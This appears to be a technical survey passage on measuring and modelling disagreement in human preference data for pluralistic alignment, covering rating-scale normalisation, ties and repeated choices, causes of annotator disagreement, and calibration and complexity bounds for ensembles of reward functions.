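To measure importance, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, and collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators said informally that naming an amount took about 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing. Some amounts clearly made sense, such as a high one for replacing a response that consisted only of a spreadsheet error, "#NAME?".

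The amounts also improved training. In one test, two candidate models differed on three prompts, and annotators said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for training on choices alone. In a more realistic test, the two methods favoured the better response about equally often, at 51.6 and 51.1 percent. Weighting the pairs by the amounts raised these figures to 56.7 and 52.8 percent. Training on amounts did worse on matters of style, which would be expected if it concentrates on more important differences.

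Using money as a common scale requires strong assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a person's satisfaction rises in proportion to money, so that five dollars is worth five times as much as one. The annotators named amounts but didn't pay them. A rich person might also offer more for an improvement than a poor person who cares about it more.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, arguing that a change of units doesn't alter anyone's preferences. That is true for each individual, but the units determine how much each person influences an average across people.

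### The same opinion on different scales

The main objection to ratings is that people use scales differently. Suppose each person privately values the responses, then grades them by a personal rule that gives better responses higher grades. One person's rule might turn values of 1, 2 and 3 into grades of 1, 2 and 3, while another's might turn them into 1, 2 and 9. These rules affect the ratings and their averages, but not the order in which each person ranks the responses. If developers know nothing about the rules, an unusually large gap between grades could mean a strong preference or a habit of using extreme grades.

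Different rating habits can also waste members of an ensemble. In the first population in this section, half the people rate A and B at 4 and 3, and the rest rate them at 2 and 1. The two halves might feel the same about both responses and differ only in how strictly they rate. Joint rating calibration would need two reward functions to reproduce these ratings, even though both would lead a tuned model to return A. Pairwise calibration would need only one, since everyone prefers A.

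The usual remedies all try to separate habits from opinions, and each requires an assumption that the ratings alone can't confirm.

The simplest way to normalise ratings by person is to subtract each person's average rating. A stronger version also divides by their standard deviation. This version assumes that people's scales differ only by a shift and a constant stretch, and that everyone rated a similar mix of responses. Otherwise, someone who happened to see bad responses would look like a strict grader. It also assumes that people are equally satisfied on average and have equally strong preferences overall, so it removes any real differences in either.

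That can reverse a result. Suppose the minority's ratings in the earlier population vary five times as much as the majority's across all prompts.

| | 60% of people | 40% of people | Average gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | +1 | −5 | −1.4 |
| After dividing by each person's spread | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

The correction is right to favour A if the minority just likes extreme numbers, but if they care more about everything, it removes the information about strength of preference that developers wanted. One could still defend it as a fairness rule that gives everyone the same total influence, but the rule would then be a decision about whose preferences count and would not measure how strong they are.

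The correction also needs many ratings from each person. If someone gives only two ratings and they differ, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation always gives +1 and −1, so only their order is left. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, a programme chair of ICML 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful."

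Developers can also ask everyone to rate the same reference responses, which serve as anchors. Suppose a strict annotator rates a poor reference 1, a good reference 3 and response A 3, while a generous annotator rates them 3, 5 and 5. Both rate A the same as the good reference. This conclusion holds however each person spaces their ratings, because it depends only on order. To measure how far a response lies between two references, developers must also assume that each person's scale is evenly spaced between them.

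Anchors work only if everyone values them equally and grades them by the same rule as other responses. A comforting religious message would be a poor anchor for the grieving user's prompt, since people disagree about how good such a response is. Gibberish is a safer anchor for the bottom of the scale. An equally uncontroversial anchor for the top is harder to find, though developers could use a good answer to a factual question if annotators grade consistently across prompts.

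**Personal thresholds.** In these models, each person has their own cut-off points between grades. A typical version is

P(grade is g or lower) = σ(t(g) − r)

where σ is the logistic function, r is the person's reward for the response, and t(g) is their threshold between grade g and the next one. A strict person has high thresholds. Unlike normalisation, this allows uneven scales, in which moving from 4 to 5 takes a much bigger improvement than moving from 3 to 4.

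But adding the same constant to someone's rewards and thresholds leaves every probability unchanged. Developers therefore can't use the model to tell a strict grader from a dissatisfied person without a further assumption. They could assume that everyone has the same reward for each response, but that would rule out the disagreement they want to study. They could instead assume that everyone has the same average reward, as in normalisation. The model also assumes that thresholds stay the same from prompt to prompt and that everyone's grades are equally noisy. The noise sets the unit of reward, so the estimated strength of a preference again depends on how consistently people answer. Five grades require four thresholds per person, so each person has to give a good number of ratings.

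### What survives arbitrary stretching

Wang and Shah make almost no assumptions about people's rating scales. They argue, against the common view, that ratings can be useful for more than their order even when those scales differ in unknown ways.

The basic case has two items and two reviewers, such as two papers submitted to a conference. Each reviewer rates one item, assigned at random. Neither reviewer compares the items, so someone with only the rankings would have to guess which is better and would be right half the time. The reviewers' scales can be anything, as long as better items get higher scores.

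Choosing the item with the higher score isn't reliably better than guessing, because one reviewer might always give higher scores than the other. In fact, Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case. But a rule with some randomness does. It chooses the higher-scoring item with probability

(1 + w(d)) / 2

where d is the difference between the scores and w is an increasing function such as d/(1 + d). The bigger the difference, the more the rule trusts it.

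Suppose the items' true values are 0.8 and 0.5, and the second reviewer adds 1 to every score. If the first reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.5, so the worse item scores 0.7 higher. If the second reviewer gets it, the scores are 1.8 and 0.5, so the better item scores 1.3 higher. The rule is right 29 percent of the time in the first case and 78 percent in the second, for an average of about 54 percent.

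This works for any scales. If reviewer 1 rates the better item, its lead is f₁(better) − f₂(worse), where f₁ and f₂ are the reviewers' scoring rules. If reviewer 2 rates it, its lead is f₂(better) − f₁(worse). The two leads add up to

[f₁(better) − f₁(worse)] + [f₂(better) − f₂(worse)]

Both brackets are positive, so correct leads are larger than misleading ones. A rule that gives larger leads more weight will therefore be right more than half the time.

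The rule's advantage over guessing can be tiny. If the second reviewer adds 10 instead of 1, the rule is right only 50.1 percent of the time, and Wang and Shah give no minimum advantage. Robustness also reduces accuracy when the reviewers' scales are undistorted. In a simulation where both reviewers reported true values, the rule made 25 percent fewer errors than guessing, while choosing the higher score would have made none.

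The result extends to larger problems. When many reviewers each rate one of two items, pairing the reviewers at random, applying the rule to each pair and taking a majority vote beats guessing whatever scales the reviewers use. Comparing mean or median ratings beats guessing only for some sets of scales. When each reviewer rates two of many items, Wang and Shah can also improve on any method that uses only rankings, if every true ordering is equally likely beforehand.

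The main limitation for pluralistic alignment is that Wang and Shah assume every item has one true value, shared by all reviewers. They leave subjectivity for later work. Their rule also estimates only which item is better, not how much better it is or how opinions vary across a population.

The same algebra shows what would happen if the raters had different tastes. Let two people's ratings be a₁ and a₂ for A, and b₁ and b₂ for B, with each person rating one response at random. The two possible leads for A are a₁ − b₂ and a₂ − b₁, so the rule chooses A more than half the time exactly when

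a₁ + a₂ > b₁ + b₂

When people's tastes differ, the rule favours the response with the higher total rating, which can depend on how much of the scale each person uses. If one person rates A one point above B and another rates B five points above A, the rule favours B. If the second person held the same opinion but used a narrower part of the scale and reported a gap of half a point, the rule would favour A.

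## What do ties, refusals and repeated answers reveal?

When half the annotators pick response A and half pick B, the split can mean at least three things. The annotators may be in two camps with firm preferences. They may all be undecided and change their preference from day to day. Or none of them may find either response better, and they pick one only because the form requires a choice. An ensemble that puts half its weight on each response is accurate for the two camps but misleading for the other two populations.

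Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, an ICML workshop paper, work out which of these possibilities the data can rule out. They score a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and anything else as 0. The zero covers ties, refusals to choose and the feeling that the two responses can't be compared. Each person has a stable average score, m, and a stable chance of giving a zero. Three numbers then describe a population's view of a pair:

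- the average direction, μ, which is the average of m across people;
- persistent disagreement, τ, which is the variance of m across people;
- the non-binary share, α, which is the average chance of a zero.

### What forced choices leave open

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference flip a fair coin when forced to choose. The share of people who pick A is then (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous forced choices reveal only μ, though this limits the other two numbers. Someone who gives a zero 30 percent of the time can't have an average score above 0.7 or below −0.7, and applying the same reasoning to everyone gives the first limit below. The second limit is on the variance, which is the average of m² minus μ². Since m² is never larger than |m|, that average is at most 1 − α.

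α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Every combination within these limits occurs in some population. For a 50–50 split, μ is zero and the only requirement is that τ and α add up to at most 1. The possible combinations form a triangle with the three populations described above at its corners and mixtures of them everywhere else. In one such mixture, 20 percent of people firmly prefer A, 20 percent firmly prefer B, 30 percent waver and 30 percent find neither better.

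In the running example, four of the ten annotators prefer A to B. Their votes alone would not distinguish them from a population in which 20 percent firmly prefer B and the other 80 percent have no preference and split their votes evenly. The share who could have no preference is smaller when the vote is lopsided. For example, if 90 percent pick A, at most 20 percent can have no preference.

### Asking twice and allowing a third answer

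Persistent disagreement becomes visible when the same people answer the same question twice, as in the correction by Shirali and colleagues. If each person answers independently both times, the product of their two answers averages m², while each answer averages μ across the population. Therefore

covariance of the two answers = average of m² − μ² = τ

τ is four times the variance in their method, because scores run from −1 to 1 and probabilities from 0 to 1. Half of τ is the chance that two different people disagree, minus the chance that one person contradicts their own earlier answer.

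To find the non-binary share, developers can add a third option, such as "neither is better", and count how many people take it.

| Population | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | People take the third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone undecided | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Neither response better | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

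The disagreement columns come from forced choices. Repeating a question doesn't distinguish undecided people from indifferent ones, and adding a third option doesn't distinguish undecided people from those with firm, opposing views, so developers need both to tell the three groups apart. Showing people three responses at a time can also reveal a hidden division, but only with a model of how people score different responses, which repeated questions don't require.

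Repeating the three-option question also shows whether the same people decline to choose each time, and whether they lean towards one response when they do choose.

A single third option still records two different reactions as the same answer. One annotator might see no difference between two short secular replies to the grieving user. Another might find the religious reply more comforting and the secular one more honest, and be unable to choose. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models the second reaction as a conflict between priorities that favour different choices, and treats indifference separately. Saravanan and colleagues show that measuring how common each reaction is requires separate options for "equal" and "can't compare".

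### How many answers does this take?

Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes for a simple decision rule. If α is above a chosen threshold, developers ask for more information. Otherwise, they personalise if τ is above its threshold and treat the disagreement as noise if it isn't. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold. For Q pairs of responses, the rule makes the right decision on every pair with probability at least 1 − δ if each pair has at least

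- 128 ln(6Q/δ)/Γ² single forced choices;
- 32 ln(6Q/δ)/Γ² repeated forced choices;
- 2 ln(6Q/δ)/Γ² three-option answers.

For one pair, with Γ at 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of error, a cautious worst-case estimate is about 61,000 single choices, 15,000 repeats and 960 three-option answers. In the paper's simulation, 512 single choices and at most 64 answers of each other kind were enough to choose reliably among the three actions, though without a guarantee for every pair.

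According to the paper's variance formulas, 400 repeats on an evenly split pair estimate τ with a standard error of at most about 0.05, and 100 three-option answers do the same for α. Both numbers are still far more than the four annotators per pair in MultiPref. With so few votes, the obvious estimate of τ is also too low on average, because the square of the observed average direction is inflated by (1 − μ²)/n for n votes. This bias is 0.25 for four votes and an even split, but a simple correction removes it. Developers who only want the average of τ over a dataset could instead repeat one question on each of a few hundred pairs.

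All the simulations use data generated from the model, so they check the mathematics but not whether people behave as the model assumes. People might remember their first answer, which would make their preferences look firmer than they are. They might also change their minds for good reasons between the two sessions.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. Answers of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had said "much better". If these had all been forced choices, a 32 percent rate of contradiction would put the average of m² at 0.36, and τ could be no higher. Ten people are too few to generalise from, but 0.36 is far below the 1 that firm camps of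 equal size would produce.

### When the coin isn't fair

People with no preference might habitually pick the longer response, or the one on the left. If they pick A with probability λ, the average forced choice is

μ + (2λ − 1)α

so even the direction of people's real preferences becomes uncertain. Suppose 20 percent of people firmly prefer B and the other 80 percent have no preference but pick A seven times in eight because it is longer. A then gets 70 percent of the votes, although everyone with a preference prefers B.

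Stable habits would also distort the results of the repeat test. If half of an indifferent population always picks the left response and the other half always picks the right, nobody contradicts themselves and τ appears to be 1. Swapping the positions the second time would expose this habit, but not a habit of picking the longer response.

Some evidence suggests that inconsistent answers lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two feedback datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these annotators had answered as if by flipping a fair coin, removing them would usually have made the majority larger, not reversed it, although small groups of annotators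 can produce some reversals by chance. Filtering also risks removing people who have thought hard about a question and feel torn.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research going back to Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers months later. They distinguish four kinds of annotation:

- a non-attitude, where the person has no preference and answers only to complete the task;
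- a constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant;
- a measurement artefact, which comes from the wording or design of the task;
- a genuine preference, which stays fairly stable across time and wording.

They recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes and interpreting constructed preferences cautiously. Someone who picks option A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for it, which can be worth learning.

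### Calibrating to noise

In Halpern and colleagues' ensembles, each reward function always casts the same vote on a pair, so the variance of votes across the ensemble is 1 − μ², where μ is now the ensemble's average vote. This is the highest persistent disagreement that the vote shares allow. A perfectly pairwise-calibrated ensemble therefore represents every split as a disagreement between groups with fixed preferences, even when the annotators were choosing at random.

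Mistaking coin flips for real disagreement does little harm if the system samples a model for each request, since people with no preference don't mind which response they receive. It matters more when users choose a reward function that seems to fit them. The apparent camps don't exist, so a user's choice between A and B doesn't predict what else they would like. In a small ensemble, members that reproduce coin flips also take places that could have gone to members representing a real minority.

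Reward functions that vote with Bradley–Terry probabilities could represent people who waver. To decide how much wavering to include, developers would need repeated answers.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded one or more likely causes for each.

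| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the AI system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
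| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. Few of the causes resemble the split over religious comfort, though some disputes about safety and refusals probably involve values. An ensemble trained on these datasets might therefore learn mostly that some people like long answers and others like short ones. That is worth knowing, but developers shouldn't present it as moral pluralism.

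The percentages are rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, checked their agreement with each other on 50 more, and inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the annotators. An annotator may have no stable preference between two responses even when they differ in length, so researchers would need repeated answers to measure how much of the disagreement persists.

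Even persistent disagreement may come from different readings of the instructions rather than different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would repeat their own answers every time. Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement, whereas an ensemble would preserve it.

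Ordinary reward models are poor at detecting these splits. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a single-score model's scores for two responses could separate diverging pairs from pairs on which people agreed, and it did slightly worse than guessing. A model that predicted both an average reward and a spread did somewhat better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Language models used as judges were no better at recognising divisions. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner on 74 percent of diverging pairs and 73 percent of pairs with high agreement. Developers who replace human votes with AI judgements could therefore lose the disagreement they want to model.

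### Calibration with a third answer

When annotators can declare a tie, each pair has three shares: p_A for people who prefer A, p_B for people who prefer B and p_T for ties. The definition of Halpern and colleagues doesn't cover this case, but it extends naturally. With hats marking the ensemble's shares, an ensemble is ε-calibrated on three-way answers if

average of ½[(p̂_A − p_A)² + (p̂_B − p_B)² + (p̂_T − p_T)²] ≤ ε

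The factor of a half makes this identical to pairwise calibration when nobody declares a tie.

Reward functions almost never give two responses exactly equal scores, so each function needs a margin, c. It votes for A if A's score is more than c higher, for B if B's score is more than c higher, and for a tie otherwise. Without a margin, the ensemble's tie share, p̂_T, is zero, and its shares for A and B together are too high by p_T, the annotators' tie share. The smallest possible error on the pair is then ¾ × p_T², however many functions the ensemble has. If half the annotators declare a tie, this error is 0.19, or a typical miss of 43 percentage points.

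Three-way calibration also gives pairwise calibration if developers split ties evenly between A and B. The error in the resulting share for A is half the difference between the errors in p̂_A and p̂_B. The square of this error is at most half the sum of the squared errors in p̂_A and p̂_B, so it is no larger than the three-way error. Pairwise calibration does not guarantee three-way calibration, because an ensemble of one function that favors A and one that favors B matches a 50–50 forced choice even when everyone would have declared a tie.

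Discarding ties, as Halpern and colleagues did with one dataset, can exaggerate both disagreement and agreement. If 10 percent of people prefer A, 5 percent prefer B and 85 percent declare a tie, discarding the ties gives A two-thirds of the votes, while splitting them evenly gives A 52.5 percent.

A margin also makes the size of score differences matter, whereas the original definition uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying a function's scores by ten could turn most of its ties into preferences unless the margin grows too. Two responses that each tie with a third also needn't tie with each other. With scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and a margin of 1, the middle response ties with both others, but the highest beats the lowest. People can behave like this when they don't notice small differences, though such a function no longer corresponds to a simple ranking with ties.

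### Tie models for a single score

Researchers have added ties to direct preference optimisation using two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested both. Let d be the score of A minus the score of B. In the Rao–Kupper model, people fail to notice differences below a threshold c, so

P(A preferred) = σ(d − c), P(B preferred) = σ(−d − c)

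and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model keeps the odds of A against B the same as in Bradley–Terry and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(tie) = 2ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν)

where ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set c to ln 3 and ν to 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. In training, a preference for A pushes its score further above B's, while a tie pulls the two scores together.

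Adding tied pairs to ordinary direct preference optimisation made models worse at translation and summarisation. The two tie models avoided this decline, and including ties kept the tuned models closer to the original model. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) used a threshold of the same form and also reported better results than the ordinary method on two language models.

Both teams trained on ties based on automatic scores rather than people's tie votes. For translation, Chen and colleagues used pairs with nearly equal automatic quality scores, and for summaries they used the pairs to which an already tuned model gave the closest scores. Guo and colleagues used responses that GPT-4 gave the same quality score. These ties therefore represent similar quality, not the share of a population that has no preference.

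A single score with a fixed threshold can't distinguish indifference from division. It predicts the same share of ties for every pair with equal scores. With the settings of Chen and colleagues, that share is 50 percent, whether the pair splits people into two firm camps or nobody cares about it. An ensemble with margins can represent division with functions that vote in opposite directions, and indifference with functions whose scores for the two options are within the margin.

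## Which guarantees hold when the feedback format changes?

All the pairwise guarantees extend in some form to multi-option choices, rankings and ratings, but a few become too weak to be useful. Halpern and colleagues proved their guarantees only for pairs, and no published paper appears to prove the whole set for other formats, so the results below are derived from the pairwise proofs except where a paper is named.

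Every format asks a question with some number of possible answers, L. A pairwise comparison has two, a best-of-slate choice from four responses has four, a full ranking of four has 24, and a rating on a five-point scale has five. Let q_a be the share of annotators who give answer a, and q̂_a the total weight of the reward functions that give it. The error on one question is

squared error = sum over all answers of (q̂_a − q_a)²

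and an ensemble's error is the average over prompts and slates. On a pair, this sum counts the same miss twice, once for each response, so it is double the error that Halpern and colleagues use. An error of 0.02 on pairs is a typical miss of ten percentage points.

### Small ensembles still exist

As in the pairwise proof, draw k annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight. The expected squared miss on answer a is again q_a(1 − q_a)/k, and adding up the answers gives

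expected squared error = (1 − sum of q_a²)/k ≤ (1 − 1/L)/k

because the sum of squares is smallest when all the shares are equal. Therefore 1/ε functions are enough for an error of ε in any format.

The number of possible answers has little effect on the limit. With 25 functions, the limit is 0.02 for pairs, 0.03 for choices from four responses and 0.038 for rankings of four. It stays below 0.04 even for rankings of ten responses, which have more than 3.6 million possible answers.

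One ensemble can also serve several formats, because a sampled annotator's reward function can produce responses in all of them. For example, developers may care about pairs, first choices and rankings. For each format, the ratio of the error to its limit averages at most 1 over random draws of the ensemble. Some draw therefore has ratios that add up to at most 3, and that ensemble keeps every error within three times its limit.

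### What a small squared error can hide

The bound for rankings looks almost too good, and the reason is the way it measures error. Suppose opinions are spread evenly over the 24 rankings of A, B, C and D, and an ensemble has eight members, each with a different ranking and a weight of 1/8. Eight rankings then have a share of 1/8 instead of 1/24, and the other 16 have no share at all:

squared error = 8 × (1/12)² + 16 × (1/24)² = 0.083

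With two options, an error of 0.083 would mean a miss of about 20 percentage points. Here, however, two thirds of the population hold a ranking that no member of the ensemble has, so the total variation distance is 2/3. The squared error is small only because the many small misses contribute very little once squared.

The error is also the same whichever eight rankings the ensemble contains. Consider two choices:

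- ABCD, DCBA, BADC, CDAB, ACBD, DBCA, BDAC and CADB;
- any eight of the twelve rankings that put A above B.

The first ensemble matches every pairwise share and every first-choice share exactly. In the second, every member prefers A to B, although only half the population does. Both have a squared error of 0.083 on rankings, so developers couldn't tell the very good ensemble from the bad one from that number alone.

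Grouping detailed answers into broader ones, such as "A above B", never increases total variation distance, so an ensemble within 0.05 of the population on whole rankings is also within 0.05 on every pairwise comparison and every first choice.

A small total variation can require a very large ensemble. If opinions are spread evenly over L answers, k functions can cover at most k of them, so the total variation is at least 1 − k/L. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 22 functions for rankings of four responses and nearly 3.3 million for rankings of ten. The ensemble size is more manageable for first choices, because the expected total variation of k sampled annotators is at most ½√((L − 1)/k), which is 0.1 for k = 75 and a slate of four.

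The order-1/ε guarantee still formally holds for rankings, but it is weak. It would be more informative to report an ensemble's errors on the pairs and first choices that the rankings imply.

### Ratings need cumulative shares

Squared error has a different fault when the answers are grades, because it ignores their order. If everyone rates a response 5, an ensemble that rates it 4 has the same error as one that rates it 1.

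Cumulative shares fix this by recording, for each grade below the top one, the share of people who give that grade or lower. A five-point scale has four such shares, and each is the proportion of people who answer yes to a yes-or-no question. The pairwise proof therefore applies directly, and k sampled annotators have an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k) on each share. Averaged over the four shares, the ensemble that answers 4 has an error of 0.25 and the one that answers 1 has an error of 1.

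The average rating is also accurate when the cumulative error is small. It equals the top grade minus the sum of the cumulative shares, so on a scale with s grades, an average squared error of ε can shift it by at most (s − 1)√ε. For ε = 0.01 and five grades, the shift is at most 0.4 of a grade.

The proof for ratings needs a stronger assumption than the proof for pairs. Each annotator's reward function must reproduce both their ranking and their grades, so its scores have to fall between the right cut-off points. Doubling all of a function's scores leaves every comparison unchanged but could turn its 3s into 5s. An ensemble trained only on comparisons has no cut-off points, so developers would have to fit them before they could measure its rating calibration.

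### Can every share be roughly right?

The bounds so far limit only the average error, so errors on particular responses can still be large. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the closest published extension of pairwise calibration, studies a stricter requirement. It compresses n people's rankings of the same responses into k equally weighted rankings. If some fraction of the original rankings share a feature, at least that fraction of the k rankings, rounded down to a whole number of rankings, must have it too.

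They first apply this rule to the places that responses occupy, that is, how many people rank a response first, how many rank it in their top two, and so on. They prove that there are always k rankings that satisfy the rule, and that a fast algorithm finds them. The proof uses a table with one column for each of the k rankings and one row for each place, filled in from the top with each response appearing as often as the rule requires. Some columns may then contain a response twice, but Hall's marriage theorem guarantees that swapping entries within rows can remove every repetition. The swaps keep each response in its row, so the number of times it appears in each place stays the same.

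If the ensemble is large enough, this addresses the worst failure of pairwise calibration, in which no ranking in the ensemble puts a popular response first. With three rankings, a response needs a third of the annotators' first choices to be guaranteed first place in at least one ranking. In the running example, B is the first choice of only three of the ten annotators, so it could still miss out. With four rankings, the threshold falls to a quarter, and A, B and C must each come first at least once.

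The rule also works for what voting theorists call solid coalitions, groups of people who all rank the same set of responses above the others, in any order. If 30 percent of people prefer both of two religious responses to every secular one, at least three out of ten rankings can also have both above every secular one.

The rule cannot always be met for pairs. For any k of at least two and any population of at least k + 2 people, there are rankings that no set of k rankings can represent proportionally on every pair. The counterexample for four people and two output rankings uses 24 responses, and an exhaustive search found none with seven or fewer, so failures may be rare on short slates. The rule can be met whenever preferences are single-peaked, which means that the responses lie along a line and people like them less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. It can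 also be met if the people can be lined up so that each pairwise preference changes at most once along the line.

All of this is consistent with the sampling bound, because the pairwise rule requires every pair to be within 1/k of the true share, while the sampling bound allows some pairs to be much further off.

For first choices, rounding gives a better bound than sampling. With k functions, developers can round each first-choice share up or down to a multiple of 1/k, which keeps the error in each share below 1/k and the squared error on a slate of ℓ responses below ℓ/k². With 25 functions and four responses, the bound is 0.0064, compared with 0.03 for sampling. Because all the weights are equal, developers could round separately for every prompt and then combine the results into k functions. But a combined function might favour religious comfort on one prompt and reject it on the next,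 which would make it useless to someone choosing a function that fits them, whereas a function sampled from the annotators reflects a real person's viewpoint.

What about choices from every slate at once? Here sampling still works, though it takes more functions. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true one, some ensemble is within η of every choice share if

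k > ln(2 × number of shares)/(2η²)

Ten responses have 5,110 choice shares across all their slates, so 462 functions are enough to approximate every share to within ten percentage points. The number of functions grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses, even though the number of slates doubles with each response added. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2021) show in *Light RUMs* that about n² bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to store approximate choices from every slate drawn from n items. Sampling is consistent with this, since it needs about n rankings and each takes about n log n bits to store.

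### How many functions does an exact match take?

For pairs, Carathéodory's theorem showed that an exact ensemble needs at most one more function than there are free numbers in the shares. The same argument works for any collection of slates. A slate of ℓ responses has ℓ − 1 free shares, because the shares add up to one. A lemma in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) implies that no equation links the shares of different slates, so developers can add up the free shares across the slates.

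For one prompt with m responses, the limits are:

- m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions for all pairs, or 46 for ten responses;
- m functions for first choices from the full slate, or 10;
- 2^(m−1)(m − 2) + 2 functions for choices from every slate, or 4,098;
- m! functions for full rankings, or about 3.6 million.

For four responses, the limits are 7, 4, 18 and 24. When m responses are rated on a five-point scale, separate ratings need at most 4m + 1 functions and joint ratings need at most 5^m. For four responses, these limits are 17 and 625.

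These are upper limits, and a population with only a few distinct rankings needs no more functions than it has rankings. But for first choices and full rankings, fewer functions than the limit are not enough when every answer has at least one supporter, because each function gives only one answer.

The limits also grow with the number of prompts, because the ensemble must use the same weights on all of them. With a thousand prompts of four responses each, the limit for pairs rises from 7 to 6,001. The number of sampled annotators needed for a given average error doesn't rise, so the approximate guarantee is much more useful in practice.

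### When is an exact match easy to find?

Finding an ensemble that exactly matches pairwise shares is NP-hard. Pairwise shares don't record which answers came from the same person, so developers have to work out which combinations could belong together. First choices from a single slate are easy to match. For each response, the ensemble can use one function that ranks it first, weighted by that response's share. Full rankings are also easy if developers have observed them, because the ensemble can consist of those rankings, weighted by their shares.

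Choices from every slate fall in between. Falmagne's test checks whether some mix of rankings fits them, using one inequality for each response in each slate. With m responses, that makes m × 2^(m−1) inequalities, or 5,120 for ten responses. The test's running time is roughly proportional to the size of the table of choices, which grows exponentially with m.

A picture due to Fiorini also shows how to find the ensemble. Each person starts with the full set of responses and removes their favourites one at a time, so each ranking is a path from the full set to the empty set. Falmagne's sums are the fractions of people who take each step. To recover an ensemble, one can follow any path whose steps all still have people on them, give that ranking the largest weight all its steps can supply, subtract that weight from each step and repeat. Each round uses up at least one step. For four responses,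 the procedure ends after at most 18 rounds, which is also Carathéodory's limit.

The answer isn't unique, though. The procedure could reconstruct either of Fishburn's populations, because everyone in both passes through the set containing C and D, and the steps don't record which direction each person came from.

In practice, developers rarely have choices from every slate. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) proves that for arbitrary collections of slates, it is NP-hard to decide whether any mix of rankings fits. The proof uses the collection of all pairs, the same case as in the theorem of Halpern and colleagues, so it doesn't show that every incomplete collection is hard. Some aren't. Chang and colleagues cite results by McFadden and by Suck that Falmagne's approach still works if, for every slate in the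 data, the data also include every larger slate that contains it, as with choices from all slates of three or more. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) derives a complete set of inequalities for data in which the choices of some alternatives are missing. According to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022), finding a manageable list of inequalities appears infeasible for pairs alone.

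Chang and colleagues handle missing slates by treating their shares as unknowns and searching for values that pass Falmagne's test. The search is still exponential, but it is fast enough for moderately sized problems. On a dataset with 25 alternatives, it cut the time for a full statistical test from 57 hours to 25 minutes. A desktop computer with 32 GB of graphics memory could handle up to 24 alternatives with two of their methods and 35 with another. Slates of chatbot responses are much shorter than that, so the hardness result is mostly a theoretical concern for a single prompt. Training neural networks that match thousands of prompts at once is harder.

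Chang and colleagues also tested choices made by two AI systems, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and found that no mix of fixed rankings fits either system's choices. If developers used such systems in place of annotators, no ensemble of any size could match the systems' choices exactly.

Approximate matching is easier. *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests*, by Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a mix of rankings that closely reproduces the given shares for pairs. *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (2023), by Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, does the same for slates of a fixed size k. Its algorithm runs in n^O(k) time for n items, which is polynomial for any fixed k but rises steeply as k grows.

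Ratings have a similar divide. To match each response's ratings separately, developers can sort the population from the lowest grade to the highest for each response and start a new function wherever any response's grade changes. This is quick, but it produces one function that gives everything low grades and another that gives everything high grades, even if nobody rates that way. Matching the joint ratings is easy if developers have observed them in full.

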